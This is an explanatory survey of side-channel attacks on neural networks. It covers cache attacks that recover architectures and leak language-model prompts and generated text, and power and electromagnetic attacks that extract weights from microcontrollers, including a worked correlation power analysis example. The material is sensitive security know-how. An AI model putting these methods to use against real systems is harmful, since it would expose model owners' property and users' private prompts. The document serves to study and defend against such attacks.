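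The attack recovered the architectures of randomly generated networks with 97.3% accuracy on Darknet, 96.4% on TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% on ONNX Runtime, which are libraries for running neural networks. Random networks are a better test than VGG or ResNet of whether the attack works on new designs. But the attacker must know which version of the library the victim uses and have a copy to study, which is the kind of software knowledge that GANRED and DeepCache are meant to avoid needing.

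Several recent cache attacks on neural networks have had other aims. *MoEcho* (2025), for example, describes an attack on the privacy of people using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a language model, on an AMD Ryzen Threadripper Pro processor. By measuring how much of the level-1 instruction cache the victim displaced, the attacker could find where each linear (fully connected) layer started and ended. These boundaries could also help an attacker divide a trace into layers, a step that Liu and colleagues leave out of DeepCache.

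In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) used Prime+Probe on an Apple M1's CPU to observe a network running on the chip's GPU. The CPU and GPU share a system-level cache, and the GPU's memory accesses leave traces in individual cache sets. The CPU's own data enters this cache only after its level-2 cache evicts it, so the attacker first has to overfill the level-2 cache.

Xu and colleagues recovered data that the networks processed, not their architectures. If someone adapted the method to recover architectures, moving a network from the CPU to a GPU on the same chip would no longer hide its architecture from a cache attacker.

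## Can the cache also reveal weights, inputs or outputs?

A cache attacker learns which memory a program used, but not the numbers stored there, so they can recover weights, inputs or outputs only if those numbers affect which code or memory the program uses. In ordinary matrix multiplication the numbers have no such effect, which is why the attacks on architectures left the weights unknown. But software that runs a neural network also performs other operations, and researchers have exploited these to recover information about images, prompts and generated text.

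### Why matrix multiplication hides the weights

To compute one number in the result, a program multiplies the entries of a row of A by the entries of a column of B and adds up the products. With three entries in each, this is

c = a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>b<sub>3</sub>

Memory accesses are data-independent when the matrix multiplication is dense, meaning that the program stores and multiplies every entry, including the zeros. The program loads a<sub>1</sub> from the same address whether a<sub>1</sub> is 0.3 or −7, then loads b<sub>1</sub>, multiplies the two, and moves on to the next pair. The loop counters determine the addresses, and the matrix sizes determine when the loops stop. Dividing the matrices into blocks changes the order of the work, but that order also depends only on the sizes.

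A ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, but it can run the same code for both. Processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers, so a program can use it to compare every value with zero.

Hong and colleagues tested whether DeepRecon could recover more than the network's architecture. They changed the inputs and weights and monitored the functions that compute with them using GCOV, a tool that records which lines of a program run. They found that TensorFlow multiplied matrices in a data-independent way, so they could not estimate the weights or the inputs.

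GCOV records which lines of code run, not the addresses of the data they load, so the test could have missed a line that reads different memory for different values. This hardly matters for dense multiplication, where the loop counters determine the addresses. It matters more for table lookups, where the same line can read any entry.

Hong and colleagues suggested that all cache attacks that target a network's instructions have this limit, and that obtaining the weights amounts to reading arbitrary memory in the victim's process. An attacker who could do that would just copy the weights. The hypothesis is plausible for dense networks, but they tested only one framework. The hypothesis also doesn't cover attacks that monitor data, or power analysis, which can recover weights because a chip's power draw varies with the numbers it processes.

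### When memory access depends on values

Some speed optimizations make a network's memory accesses depend on its data. For example, a program might skip multiplications by zero. ReLUs produce many zeros, so the amount of work would then vary with the input, and an attacker might be able to estimate how many values were zero.

Sparse formats could reveal roughly where a network's non-zero weights are. A developer can set the least important weights to zero and store only the others, along with their positions. The program uses these positions to decide which input values to load, so an attacker could infer the positions from its memory accesses. The attacker still wouldn't know the weights' values, and the positions would be imprecise because one 64-byte cache line holds 16 four-byte numbers.

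The evidence that anyone has recovered weights through a CPU's cache is weak. Hong and colleagues mention a 2018 attack that extracted weights by monitoring memory accesses, but it targeted a specialised accelerator and required physical access. *Detokenization Leaks* says earlier cache attacks reconstructed "model architectures and weights", but cites three papers for both without saying which recovered weights.

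Table lookups are a more practical source of leaks. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up each one in an embedding table, which has a row of weights for every token. *Detokenization Leaks* describes two earlier attacks that monitored this table with Flush+Reload or a similar method. The attacker learns which row the model read, and therefore which token it was processing, but not the weights in the row. One of the attacks partially recovered API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to an online service.

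Both attacks need the attacker and the victim to share the memory that holds the model's data, which is less common than sharing library code. One also requires the CPU to do the lookup. If the whole model fits on a GPU, as it often does, the lookup happens there and this attack doesn't work.

### Predicted labels

In *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* (2022), Wang, Hafiz and colleagues reported that cache traces can reveal how an image-recognition network labels its input. They used Flush+Reload to observe the victim as it ran the network's operations, built a database of these observations, and trained a classifier to predict the label of an unknown input.

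The experiments covered six versions of DenseNet, VGG and MobileNet. MobileNet v1 was the most vulnerable. The attack succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker only had to distinguish sensitive labels from all others, and 75.6% of the time when they had to identify the exact label. The 99% is hard to judge without knowing how common the sensitive labels were. If nine in ten inputs had other labels, an attacker who always guessed "other" would be right 90% of the time.

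Some of the victims were dynamic networks, which change their architecture to suit the input. Their leak is easy to explain because different inputs run different layers. The attack also worked on static networks, which is more surprising because they run the same layers every time. Some function outside the matrix multiplication may have handled certain values differently. The classifier may also have learned something unrelated to the network, such as changes in background activity if the researchers recorded the images of each class together.

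### Images

Yuan, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Private Image Reconstruction from System Side Channels Using Generative Models*, reconstructed whole pictures from a leak in the software that opens image files, not in a neural network. Libraries that decompress JPEG and PNG files, such as libjpeg and uPNG, access different memory addresses for different pictures. An image-recognition service has to decompress an uploaded file before its network can process it, so the picture can leak even if the network's own memory accesses don't depend on its input.

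Each trace contained between 700,000 and 1.3 million records, of which only a small part depended on the picture. Yuan and colleagues trained one network on pairs of traces and images, so that it learned to produce a rough image from a trace. A generative adversarial network then sharpened the result. To measure how much of the picture survived, they checked how often the original was the most similar image in a group of candidates:

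| Type of image | Correct match among 100 | Correct match among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| People performing actions | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| Bedrooms | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Random guess | 1% | 0.2% |

These results are probably close to the best an attacker could achieve. Yuan and colleagues used Pin, a tool that logs every memory access a program makes, and calculated the cache line from each address instead of measuring the cache. A real attacker would miss some accesses and record others from different programs. With Prime+Probe, the attacker would also see only the cache set, not the exact line.

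The attacker also has to know roughly what kind of image to expect. Yuan and colleagues trained the networks that produced the table's results on images of the same type as the victim's. When they trained on a general collection of images instead, the success rate among 100 candidates fell to 4.4%.

A sharp reconstruction can also be misleading, because a network trained on faces will produce a convincing face even if the trace contains little information. Yuan and colleagues ran the original and reconstructed faces through a commercial image-analysis service. The service assigned the reconstruction the same gender for 87% of the original faces it had classified as female, but only 61% of those it had classified as male.

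Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, looked for a similar leak in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Older models resize every image to the same square. Newer ones, such as LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, preserve more detail by cutting the image into a grid that suits its shape and adding a small version of the whole image. If the grid is m by n, the model processes

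m × n + 1

patches. A tall image with a 1-by-2 grid gives three patches, and a square one with a 2-by-2 grid gives five. On an Intel Core i7-13700, the model took about 49 seconds for tall images and 111 seconds for square ones. On an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X, it took 18 and 29 seconds. Any program on the computer can notice such a difference by observing how long the processor stays busy, without measuring the cache.

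Hadad and Guri compared cache misses when the images had the same shape. On the Intel processor, which has a 30 MB last-level cache, the model caused an average of 16.9 billion cache misses for random noise, 17.6 billion for documents and 17.9 billion for X-rays. On the AMD processor, which has a 64 MB cache, noise and X-rays both caused 4.6 billion. Hadad and Guri attribute this to the larger cache, but the two processors differ in other ways too.

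Hadad and Guri then trained a small decision tree to distinguish four kinds of image on the Intel machine, two of them tall and two square. It was right 84% of the time. Running time alone perfectly separated the tall images from the square ones. That would give about 50% accuracy if the classes were equally common, so the cache misses added the rest. The tree identified 93% of the X-rays but only 67% of the technical drawings. But a program generated all the images, and real X-rays and documents are likely to vary more.

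Hadad and Guri's explanation is that the model's attention layers, which relate the parts of an image to one another, use more memory when the image has more detail. This is doubtful, because an attention layer normally does the same dense multiplications for every image of a given size. Hadad and Guri didn't test these layers separately, so the 6% difference between noise and X-rays could have come from other work, such as decompressing the file or writing longer answers about some pictures.

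The attack also differs from the others by reading hardware counters, where the processor records events such as cache misses, instead of timing the attacker's own memory accesses. On Linux, whether ordinary programs can read these counters depends on the system's settings.

### Prompts in mixture-of-experts models

In a dense language model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into modules called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses six per token. The router's choice depends on the text, so the text affects which weights the program loads.

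When the model processes the prompt, it groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An expert that handles more tokens takes longer. In *MoEcho*, the attacker runs on the same core as the victim and measures how much of the level-1 and level-2 caches the victim occupies over time. The attacker uses these measurements to estimate how many tokens each expert handles. The estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true counts.

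The loads vary with the subject of the prompt, but they can't show its exact words. Prompts about the common cold and haemophilia produced significantly different loads in 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, the number was only 85.

To use these differences, the attacker records the loads for prompts they have chosen and trains a classifier on them. *MoEcho* used 8,000 examples for training. With loads measured through the cache, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time about which of 116 illnesses a health record mentioned.

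That figure applies to artificial records of about 50 tokens that all followed a template the attacker knew. Only the personal details changed between records, which made the illness much easier to identify. Accuracy on freely worded prompts was 56.5% for short ones and 68.8% for long ones. The researchers recorded those loads directly in the software, so an attacker measuring the cache would probably do somewhat worse. Still, random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so the loads reveal a good deal about the prompt.

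How much information leaks depends on the model's design. The attack recovered the illness from fewer than 10% of the freely worded prompts on TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer. With so few experts, very different prompts can produce similar loads.

The researchers also reconstructed 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers by monitoring memory pages, which the operating system can move out of main memory and bring back when a program needs them. The pages that came back showed which experts the model had used. The researchers did not use the cache for this because a single expert does not fit in it, so after each token the cache contains traces of only the last expert that ran.

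### Generated text

*Detokenization Leaks* describes a leak that affects dense models as well. A language model outputs a series of token numbers, and the program looks up each number in a table to get the corresponding text. The lookup usually happens on the CPU, even if the model itself runs on a GPU. Each token number makes the program read a different table entry, so different tokens leave different traces in the cache.

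For a table stored as a simple array, the paper gives a formula for the level-1 cache set that each lookup uses. With typical x86 sizes, it simplifies to

set = ⌊(r × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋

where r is the token number, E is the size of a table entry in bytes, 4,096 is the size of a memory page, and 64 is the size of a cache line. The brackets mean rounding down, so the result is a whole number from 0 to 63. Phi-3-mini, a small language model, has about 32,000 tokens, so around 500 of them share each set. For Llama-3, with 128,000 tokens, the number is around 2,000.

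A single observation therefore reveals little about which token the model produced. When the researchers tried to identify tokens one at a time, they got less than 1% right. But only some sequences of tokens make sense as sentences, so the researchers sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces. They then trained another language model to turn a sequence of groups back into text, using context to choose between the possible words.

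To score the results, they asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original, or, for program code, whether it did the same thing:

| Test | Reconstructions judged successful |
|---|---|
| General chat, whole answers | 57–87% |
| General chat, first 32 tokens | 26–62% |
| Medical chat, whole answers | 60–93% |
| Program code, whole answers | 49–96% |
| General chat on a newer Intel processor, first 32 tokens | 32–38% |
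| Live test on OpenClaw, first 32 tokens | 30% |

The ranges cover different models, computers and software. For medical chat, the paper's text gives 78–93%, but its table includes a result of 59.8%.

The judge was sometimes too lenient. In one case, it accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a successful reconstruction of one about the symptoms of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The scores therefore overstate how often an attacker would learn what the answer was about.

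The live test best shows how well a real attack would work. In most of the other tests, the researchers recorded each token's lookup many times in advance and then matched the recordings to existing texts. In the live test, they recorded the lookups while OpenClaw, a program that runs AI assistants on a personal computer, was answering prompts. The success rate was about half that of the most similar controlled test. The researchers attributed the difference to extra noise and less precise timing.

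The attacker uses Flush+Reload on shared library code to detect when a lookup is about to happen, and Prime+Probe to observe the lookup itself, so they don't need to share the table with the victim. They must run on the same physical core as the victim, which is possible on processors that let two programs use one core at once.

Attackers also have to send their own prompts to the same running copy of the model to learn which traces belong to which tokens. In one test, 250 prompts designed for this purpose were enough and took about six minutes. About 7,650 ordinary prompts worked nearly as well and would attract less attention. If the victim restarts the program, the table moves in memory and attackers have to start again.

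The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim is running. The attack can't reveal the model's architecture or weights, because the table contains only pieces of text.

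## How do power measurements reveal a network on an embedded device?

The weights of a dense network don't affect which memory the processor uses, but they slightly affect how much power it draws. An attacker who attaches an instrument to the device can measure these differences and work out the weights as well as the architecture. Researchers have mostly done this on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in products such as fitness trackers and smart-home devices. These usually run a network's operations one at a time, so each operation shows up separately in the measurements.

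### Why power depends on the numbers

A chip represents numbers as bits, using transistors that switch between off (0) and on (1). Switching draws current. In a survey of these attacks, Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for the power this takes:

P = αCV<sup>2</sup>f

Here C is the capacitance the circuit must charge, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of transistors that switch. The voltage and clock frequency usually stay the same during a computation, but α depends on the data.

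Attackers predict the chip's power use with one of two counts. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a value. On many microcontrollers the two counts are equal, because the chip resets the wires that carry data to zero before each instruction. Loading a 6 (110 in binary) then switches two wires, and loading a 7 (111) switches three.

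The attacker measures the power by putting a small resistor in the supply line and recording the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. The changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, so a probe held close to the chip picks up a similar signal. The same analysis works on both kinds of recording, and researchers often call both "power analysis".

### Simple power analysis

In simple power analysis, the attacker examines one or a few power traces and identifies the operations by their shape and duration. Cryptographers have used the method since the late 1990s to read secret keys. When applied to a neural network, it reveals much of the architecture.

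Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, found that they could count a network's neurons by eye. A neuron appears in the trace as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function, and the two look quite different. In one network, they found a pattern of 20 multiplications and a ReLU that repeated 50 times. The layer therefore had 50 neurons, each with 20 inputs from the layer before. (The paper's caption calls this the third hidden layer, but from the layer sizes it must be the fourth.)

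The duration of the activation function shows which one it is. On an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, Batina and colleagues timed each function 2,000 times with random inputs:

| Activation function | Shortest, in microseconds | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

Sigmoid and tanh take about the same time on average, but tanh is much faster for some inputs, so an attacker can tell them apart by timing them on several inputs. The method Yan and colleagues proposed for cache attacks could only distinguish them from ReLU, not from each other.

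Less detailed measurements reveal less. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a model that estimates the power a whole convolutional layer uses from its number of multiplications and additions:

P = (p<sub>m</sub> + p<sub>a</sub>) × LWNCF<sup>2</sup> / S<sup>2</sup>

The input is L by W with C channels, the layer has N filters of width F and a stride of S, and p<sub>m</sub> and p<sub>a</sub> are the average power for one multiplication and one addition. Like the total time of a matrix multiplication, the total power gives only a product of the layer's dimensions, so a layer with twice as many filters and half as many input channels would use the same amount of power.

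### Correlation power analysis

The weights affect the signal too little for an attacker to read them from a single trace. In correlation power analysis, the attacker runs the device many times on known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how the signal should vary if the guess is right, and compares the prediction with the measurements.

Suppose the device multiplies each input by a secret weight, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5. They send the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7, calculate the products for each guess, and count the ones in each product. The readings in the last column are invented. They assume that the weight is really 5, and that each one-bit adds about 1 unit to a background level of 3:

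| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | One-bits | Product if the weight is 5 | One-bits | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 (110) | 2 | 10 (1010) | 2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 5.9 |

The attacker then calculates the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the readings. If h<sub>i</sub> is the predicted number of one-bits for input i, t<sub>i</sub> is the reading, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages, then

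r = Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄) / √( Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)<sup>2</sup> × Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)<sup>2</sup> )

A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation is 0.10 for a weight of 3 and 0.99 for a weight of 5, so the attacker chooses 5. Most of the difference comes from the third input, where the predicted number of one-bits is two for a weight of 3 and four for a weight of 5. The background level doesn't matter, because the formula only uses differences from the average.

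Four readings are enough here because there are only two guesses and little noise. A real attacker tests hundreds of guesses on much noisier signals. They also don't know exactly when the chip stores the product, so they calculate the correlation at every point in the trace and look for the highest peak.

The attack in the example couldn't distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 10. Doubling a number in binary adds a zero at the end, so each product would have the same number of ones with either weight. Real attacks avoid this problem by examining different parts of the stored number separately.

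### How CSI NN recovers the weights

Batina and colleagues combined both kinds of analysis to recover whole networks. Their preprint, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), called the method a power side channel, but they used an electromagnetic probe. They targeted the ATmega328P and an ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit processor running at 84 MHz. The attacker could choose the inputs and observe the outputs but had no access to the training data.

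Most of the networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Such a number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the significant digits:

value = ± mantissa × 2<sup>exponent</sup>

For example, 0.89 is 1.78 × 2<sup>−1</sup>. The ATmega328P handles the 32 bits as four bytes, so the attacker can test guesses for each byte separately. This also solves the doubling problem, because 5 and 10 have the same mantissa but different exponents.

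In one test, Batina and colleagues assumed that the weight was between −5 and 5 and that two decimal places were enough. That leaves about 1,000 candidates, or 500 without the sign. In another test, they guessed only the first seven bits of the mantissa, which leaves 128 candidates. They used 1,000 traces in these experiments.

To recover a whole network, the attacker works through it from the input:

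1. Send random inputs and record a trace for each.
2. Find each weight of a first-layer neuron by correlation.
3. Check whether the next neuron belongs to the same layer. If it does, its multiplications will correlate best with the network's inputs. If it belongs to the next layer, they will correlate best with the outputs of the neurons already recovered.
4. Identify the activation function from its duration, and calculate the layer's outputs.
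5. Treat those outputs as the known inputs of the next layer, and repeat.

The attacker needs the third step because the layers of a fully connected network look so similar in the trace that the boundaries between them are faint. The attacker can reuse the same traces for every layer.

Batina and colleagues say that the work required for the attack grows linearly with the size of the network, which is true if size means the number of weights. Doubling the neurons in every layer roughly quadruples the weights, and therefore the work.

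### How close the copies were

Batina and colleagues tested three larger networks on the Cortex-M3. The first, taken from earlier research, was a fully connected network that helps recover encryption keys from side-channel traces. The second recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The third was a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

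| Network | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel analysis, four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| MNIST, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional, three pooling and one fully connected layer | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The MNIST network has about 279,000 weights, and the average error in the recovered weights was about 0.0025. The evidence for the other networks is less direct, because two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, and Batina and colleagues don't report how often the copies gave the same answers as the originals.

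The number of traces needed depends on the chip and on how the program stores its numbers. The Cortex-M3 gave a noisier signal than the ATmega328P and needed about twice as many measurements. The convolutional network used 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. The correct weight stood out after about 10,000 traces when the program converted each product back to 8 bits, and after about 50,000 when it kept the product in a larger temporary variable. For comparison, Sanjaya and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a complete AES encryption key from a programmable chip with 1,500 traces.

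Batina and colleagues averaged ten runs of the network for each side-channel trace to reduce noise, so recording one trace took just over a second. At that rate, 50,000 traces would take about 14 hours.

Laboratory conditions made the attack easier. Batina and colleagues opened the chips' packaging to get a better signal, and the device indicated when each computation started and stopped. They argue that with better antennas the attack would also work on unopened chips, but they did not test this.

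### How Leaky Nets uses timing

In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) measured the supply current and used the traces mainly to time each operation. This let them recover weights without correlating power with guesses at their values. They assumed that the attacker can choose the inputs and already knows the number of layers and neurons, for example from the CSI NN attack.

The central idea is to find the input at which a neuron's sum changes sign. On these chips, ReLU takes a different amount of time for positive and negative numbers, so the attacker can see the sign in the trace. They set every input to zero except one, then raise that input from 0 towards 255. At the point where the sign changes, the sum is about zero:

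input × weight + bias ≈ 0

The weight is therefore about −bias / input.

Maji and colleagues give an example with whole numbers. A neuron has a bias of 108, which the attacker doesn't know. Five of its inputs change the sign of its sum, at the values 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14. The attacker compares these values with a table of all possible weights and biases, and finds that only a bias of 108 fits all five. The weights are then −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8. For the weight −7, for example, 108 / 7 is about 15.4, so the sum first becomes negative when the input reaches 16.

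The positive weights cause no sign change, because they push the sum further above zero. To find them, the attacker sets the input with weight −1 to 200. This changes the starting sum to 108 − 200 = −92, so raising an input with a positive weight can now bring the sum back to zero. Sign changes at input values of 46, 23 and 19 give weights of 2, 4 and 5.

To recover floating-point weights, the attacker also needs to know how long each multiplication takes. A chip without a floating-point unit multiplies in software, and the time depends on the two mantissas. Maji and colleagues timed 128 input mantissas with 128 weight mantissas on the ATmega328P and found that each weight mantissa had a unique pattern of times. The attacker compares the victim's pattern with these to find the mantissa, then uses the sign changes to find the exponent.

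This gives a neuron's weights only up to a common factor. In the paper's example, all the recovered values are four times too large. In a hidden layer this doesn't matter, because ReLU preserves the factor and the next layer's recovered weights compensate for it. In the last layer, different factors for different classes could change which class scores highest. But Maji and colleagues note that the timing of the score comparison leaks more information, which should help the attacker find the factors.

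Binary networks are the easiest target because every weight is either 1 or −1. Reversing an input's sign takes extra time, so the attacker can read all the weights from the timing and needs sign changes only to find the biases.

Maji and colleagues tested the attack on floating-point, fixed-point and binary versions of a two-layer MNIST network running on an ATmega328P. They recovered the floating-point weights and biases with an error below 1%, and the fixed-point and binary ones exactly. They found similar timing differences in multiplication and ReLU on an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip, but don't report recovering a whole network on either.

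They also give no total number of traces. Stepping each of an MNIST image's 784 inputs through 256 values would take about 200,000 inferences, though each inference would show the sign of every neuron in the first layer. A binary search would find one neuron's sign change in eight tries, so a careful attacker could probably use fewer than 200,000 inferences.

### Recovering the inputs

An attacker who already knows the weights can use the same measurements to find the input. Batina and colleagues did this in their preprint with a single trace. Every neuron in the first layer multiplies the same input values by its own weights, so each unknown value is multiplied many times in one inference. The attacker cuts the trace into one piece per multiplication and tests guesses of the input against all the pieces. This took at least 20 multiplications. Batina and colleagues recommend at least 40 neurons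 in the first hidden layer but don't explain why they double the number.

Maji and colleagues recovered exact images from the time the ATmega328P took to convert, multiply or divide the pixel values. They found this harder on the other chips. The RISC-V processor has a hardware divider that always takes the same time, so division times don't reveal the inputs.

### Combining traces with labels

An obvious defence against Leaky Nets is to make ReLU take the same time for every input. Maji and colleagues proposed doing this with a bit mask. The program copies the number's sign bit across a row of bits and inverts them, which gives all ones for a positive number and all zeros for a negative one. Applying this mask keeps a positive number and sets a negative one to zero.

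The duration no longer reveals the sign, but the power still can, because all ones and all zeros have very different Hamming weights. Maji and colleagues themselves found that a statistical test could distinguish the two groups with more than 25 measurements.

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this remaining leak. The researchers recorded electromagnetic traces from an STM32F767ZI, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor. The manufacturer's neural network software uses a ReLU of this kind. The attacker knows the architecture and sees the network's final label, such as "cat", but not its scores for each class.

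The attack finds each neuron's weights in three stages:

1. Find inputs that bring the neuron's sum to zero. The attacker first sorts the traces into two groups by similarity, one for positive sums and one for negative. They then take an input from each group and test the point halfway between them. By repeatedly halving the distance, they find a point very close to where the sign changes.
2. Solve for the weights. Each such point gives a linear equation, because the weighted inputs and the bias add up to zero. With enough equations, the attacker can calculate the weights and bias up to a common factor.
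3. Find the factor's sign. The attacker doesn't know which group of traces is the positive one, so they try one possibility for the whole layer. If it is wrong, the equations for the next layer won't fit together.

The attacker repeats this for each layer except the last, which they train on the labels they have collected.

This method resembles the one in Leaky Nets, but the attacker doesn't need a table of multiplication times or a ReLU whose duration varies. It also improves on attacks that use only a network's outputs. In those attacks, the attacker has to infer from the final output that some neuron has changed sign, and a max-pooling layer can hide the change. With the trace, the attacker can see which neuron changed.

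Coqueret and colleagues found that the copy gave the same answer as the original 93.2% of the time for a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, and 88.4% of the time for a shortened version of MobileNetV1, an image-recognition network for phones. The shortened network has more varied layers than earlier targets, but with only 5,234 parameters, it is much smaller than the networks people usually run on phones.

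The researchers also used the copies to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. About 96% of these also fooled the original network, so even an imperfect copy can be very useful to an attacker.

The number of measurements could be a serious obstacle. The large network's first layer has 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons. The method needs at least one equation for each unknown value, so that layer alone requires at least about 1.6 million points, and finding each point takes several inferences.

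### Rounding, biases and accumulated errors

Small rounding errors in recovered weights have mattered less than errors in recovered encryption keys, where a single wrong bit makes the key useless. In an example from Batina and colleagues, the true weight was 0.89, but the correlation was highest for 0.890625, the closest value that seven mantissa bits can represent. An error of 0.07% will rarely change a network's answer.

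Biases are harder to find by correlation because the program adds them instead of multiplying them by a known input. The procedure in *CSI NN* has no separate step for them, although Batina and colleagues conclude that the attack can recover all the sensitive parameters. Coqueret and colleagues classify the attack's recovery of weights and biases as incomplete, and cite later research that found problems with biases, ReLU and accumulated errors. ReLU probably causes difficulty because it sets many of the next layer's inputs to zero, and multiplying a weight by zero reveals nothing about the weight.

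Errors can accumulate because the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the weights recovered for earlier layers. A mistake in one layer makes the predictions for the next less accurate. In the CSI NN experiments, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points, but those networks had no more than seven layers, while current image-recognition networks often have dozens.

### Parallel hardware

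All of these attacks require the attacker to distinguish individual operations. Specialised accelerators and GPUs carry out many multiplications at once, so the signal combines the effects of many weights. Maji and colleagues say their method may not work directly on such hardware, though larger tables and carefully chosen inputs might help.

Attackers can still recover the architecture on some parallel hardware. Maia, Xiao and colleagues measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable and, according to Coqueret and colleagues, used it to reconstruct ResNet and VGG architectures. Coqueret and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack that used correlation analysis to extract weights from a GPU, so parallel hardware makes weight recovery harder but not impossible.

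Sanjaya and colleagues describe a growing group of attacks that measure power through software, for example with RAPL, the energy counter in x86 processors. These attacks need no probe, but most of the evidence that an attacker can recover a complete set of weights still comes from small networks on microcontrollers, measured with an instrument on or near the chip.

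## How do cache attacks and power attacks differ in threat model and hardware?

A cache attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor as the victim, often on a remote server. A power attacker usually has physical access to the device and holds a probe next to its chip, though some measure the processor's power use through software instead. This difference in access affects how many runs the attacker needs to observe, what they must know beforehand and whether they can recover the weights.

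### Access and equipment

Yan and colleagues consider a cloud service that runs neural networks for its customers. Some of these services let customers upload their own code, so an attacker can sign up as a customer, and the scheduling software can't distinguish the attacker's program from anyone else's. In *DeepCache*, Liu and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who has the rights of a normal user but no measuring equipment and no access to the system's monitoring tools.

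*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual attacker on a small device. This attacker has the device, can send it inputs and see its answers, and can measure its power use or radiation. They may also practise on a second device of the same type. Batina and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a product legally to copy the network inside it.

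Copying a network straight from the device's memory is much easier than a side-channel attack, but manufacturers often block the debugging port or scramble the code. Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) argue in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* that side-channel attacks become worthwhile on devices with such protection.

Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, combined features of both families. They recovered architectures from a server processor's power use, but read it with RAPL, the processor's own energy counter, instead of a probe. In the table, the attacks down to DeepTheft require a program on the victim's processor, and the rest require the device and a probe or other instrument:

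| Attack | Processor or chip | Channel | What else the attacker needs | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon, Hong and colleagues | Intel i7-4600M | Cache, Flush+Reload | Shared copy of the framework | Types and order of layers |
| Hong and colleagues, 2020 | Intel E3-1245v6 | Cache, Flush+Reload | Shared framework, rules of the search space | Exact architectures of two systems |
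| Cache Telepathy, Yan and colleagues | Intel Xeon E3 | Cache, either method | Knowledge of the matrix library | 16 candidates for VGG-16, 512 for ResNet-50 (on OpenBLAS) |
| DeepCache, Liu and colleagues | Intel i7-9700K | Cache, Prime+Probe | The victim's compiler, database of layers | Most layers of two networks |
| DeepTheft, Gao and colleagues | Intel Xeon W-2123 | Power, through RAPL | Permission to read RAPL, thousands of training traces | Types, order and sizes of layers |
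| CSI NN, Batina and colleagues | ATmega328P, ARM Cortex-M3 | Electromagnetic | Known inputs | Architecture and weights |
| Leaky Nets, Maji and colleagues | ATmega328P | Timing, from supply current | Chosen inputs, known architecture | Weights and inputs |
| Coqueret and colleagues | STM32F767ZI (ARM Cortex-M7) | Electromagnetic | Chosen inputs, labels, known architecture | Close copies of two networks |
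| Chmielewski and Weissbart | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Electromagnetic | Control over inputs | Number of layers and neurons, activation functions |

### Inputs, runs and knowledge of the software

The network's input hardly matters to a cache attacker. Liu and colleagues point out that random noise would work, which helps when the attacker doesn't know what a valid input looks like, as with a private medical system. One inference can also be enough, as in Hong and colleagues' 2020 attack.

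To recover the weights, a power attacker must know the inputs and observe many runs, between about 1,000 and 50,000 in the CSI NN attacks. Recovering only the architecture takes far fewer runs. Chmielewski and Weissbart used a few dozen traces, and the choice of inputs didn't matter.

Both kinds of attacker need to know something about the software. Most cache attacks require the attacker to know where particular functions are in a library, or how the library divides its matrices. A power attacker needs to know the order of operations and the format of the numbers. Batina and colleagues examined the compiled program to confirm how the microcontroller stored its numbers. This was easier than it would be on a locked product because they had written the program themselves in C.

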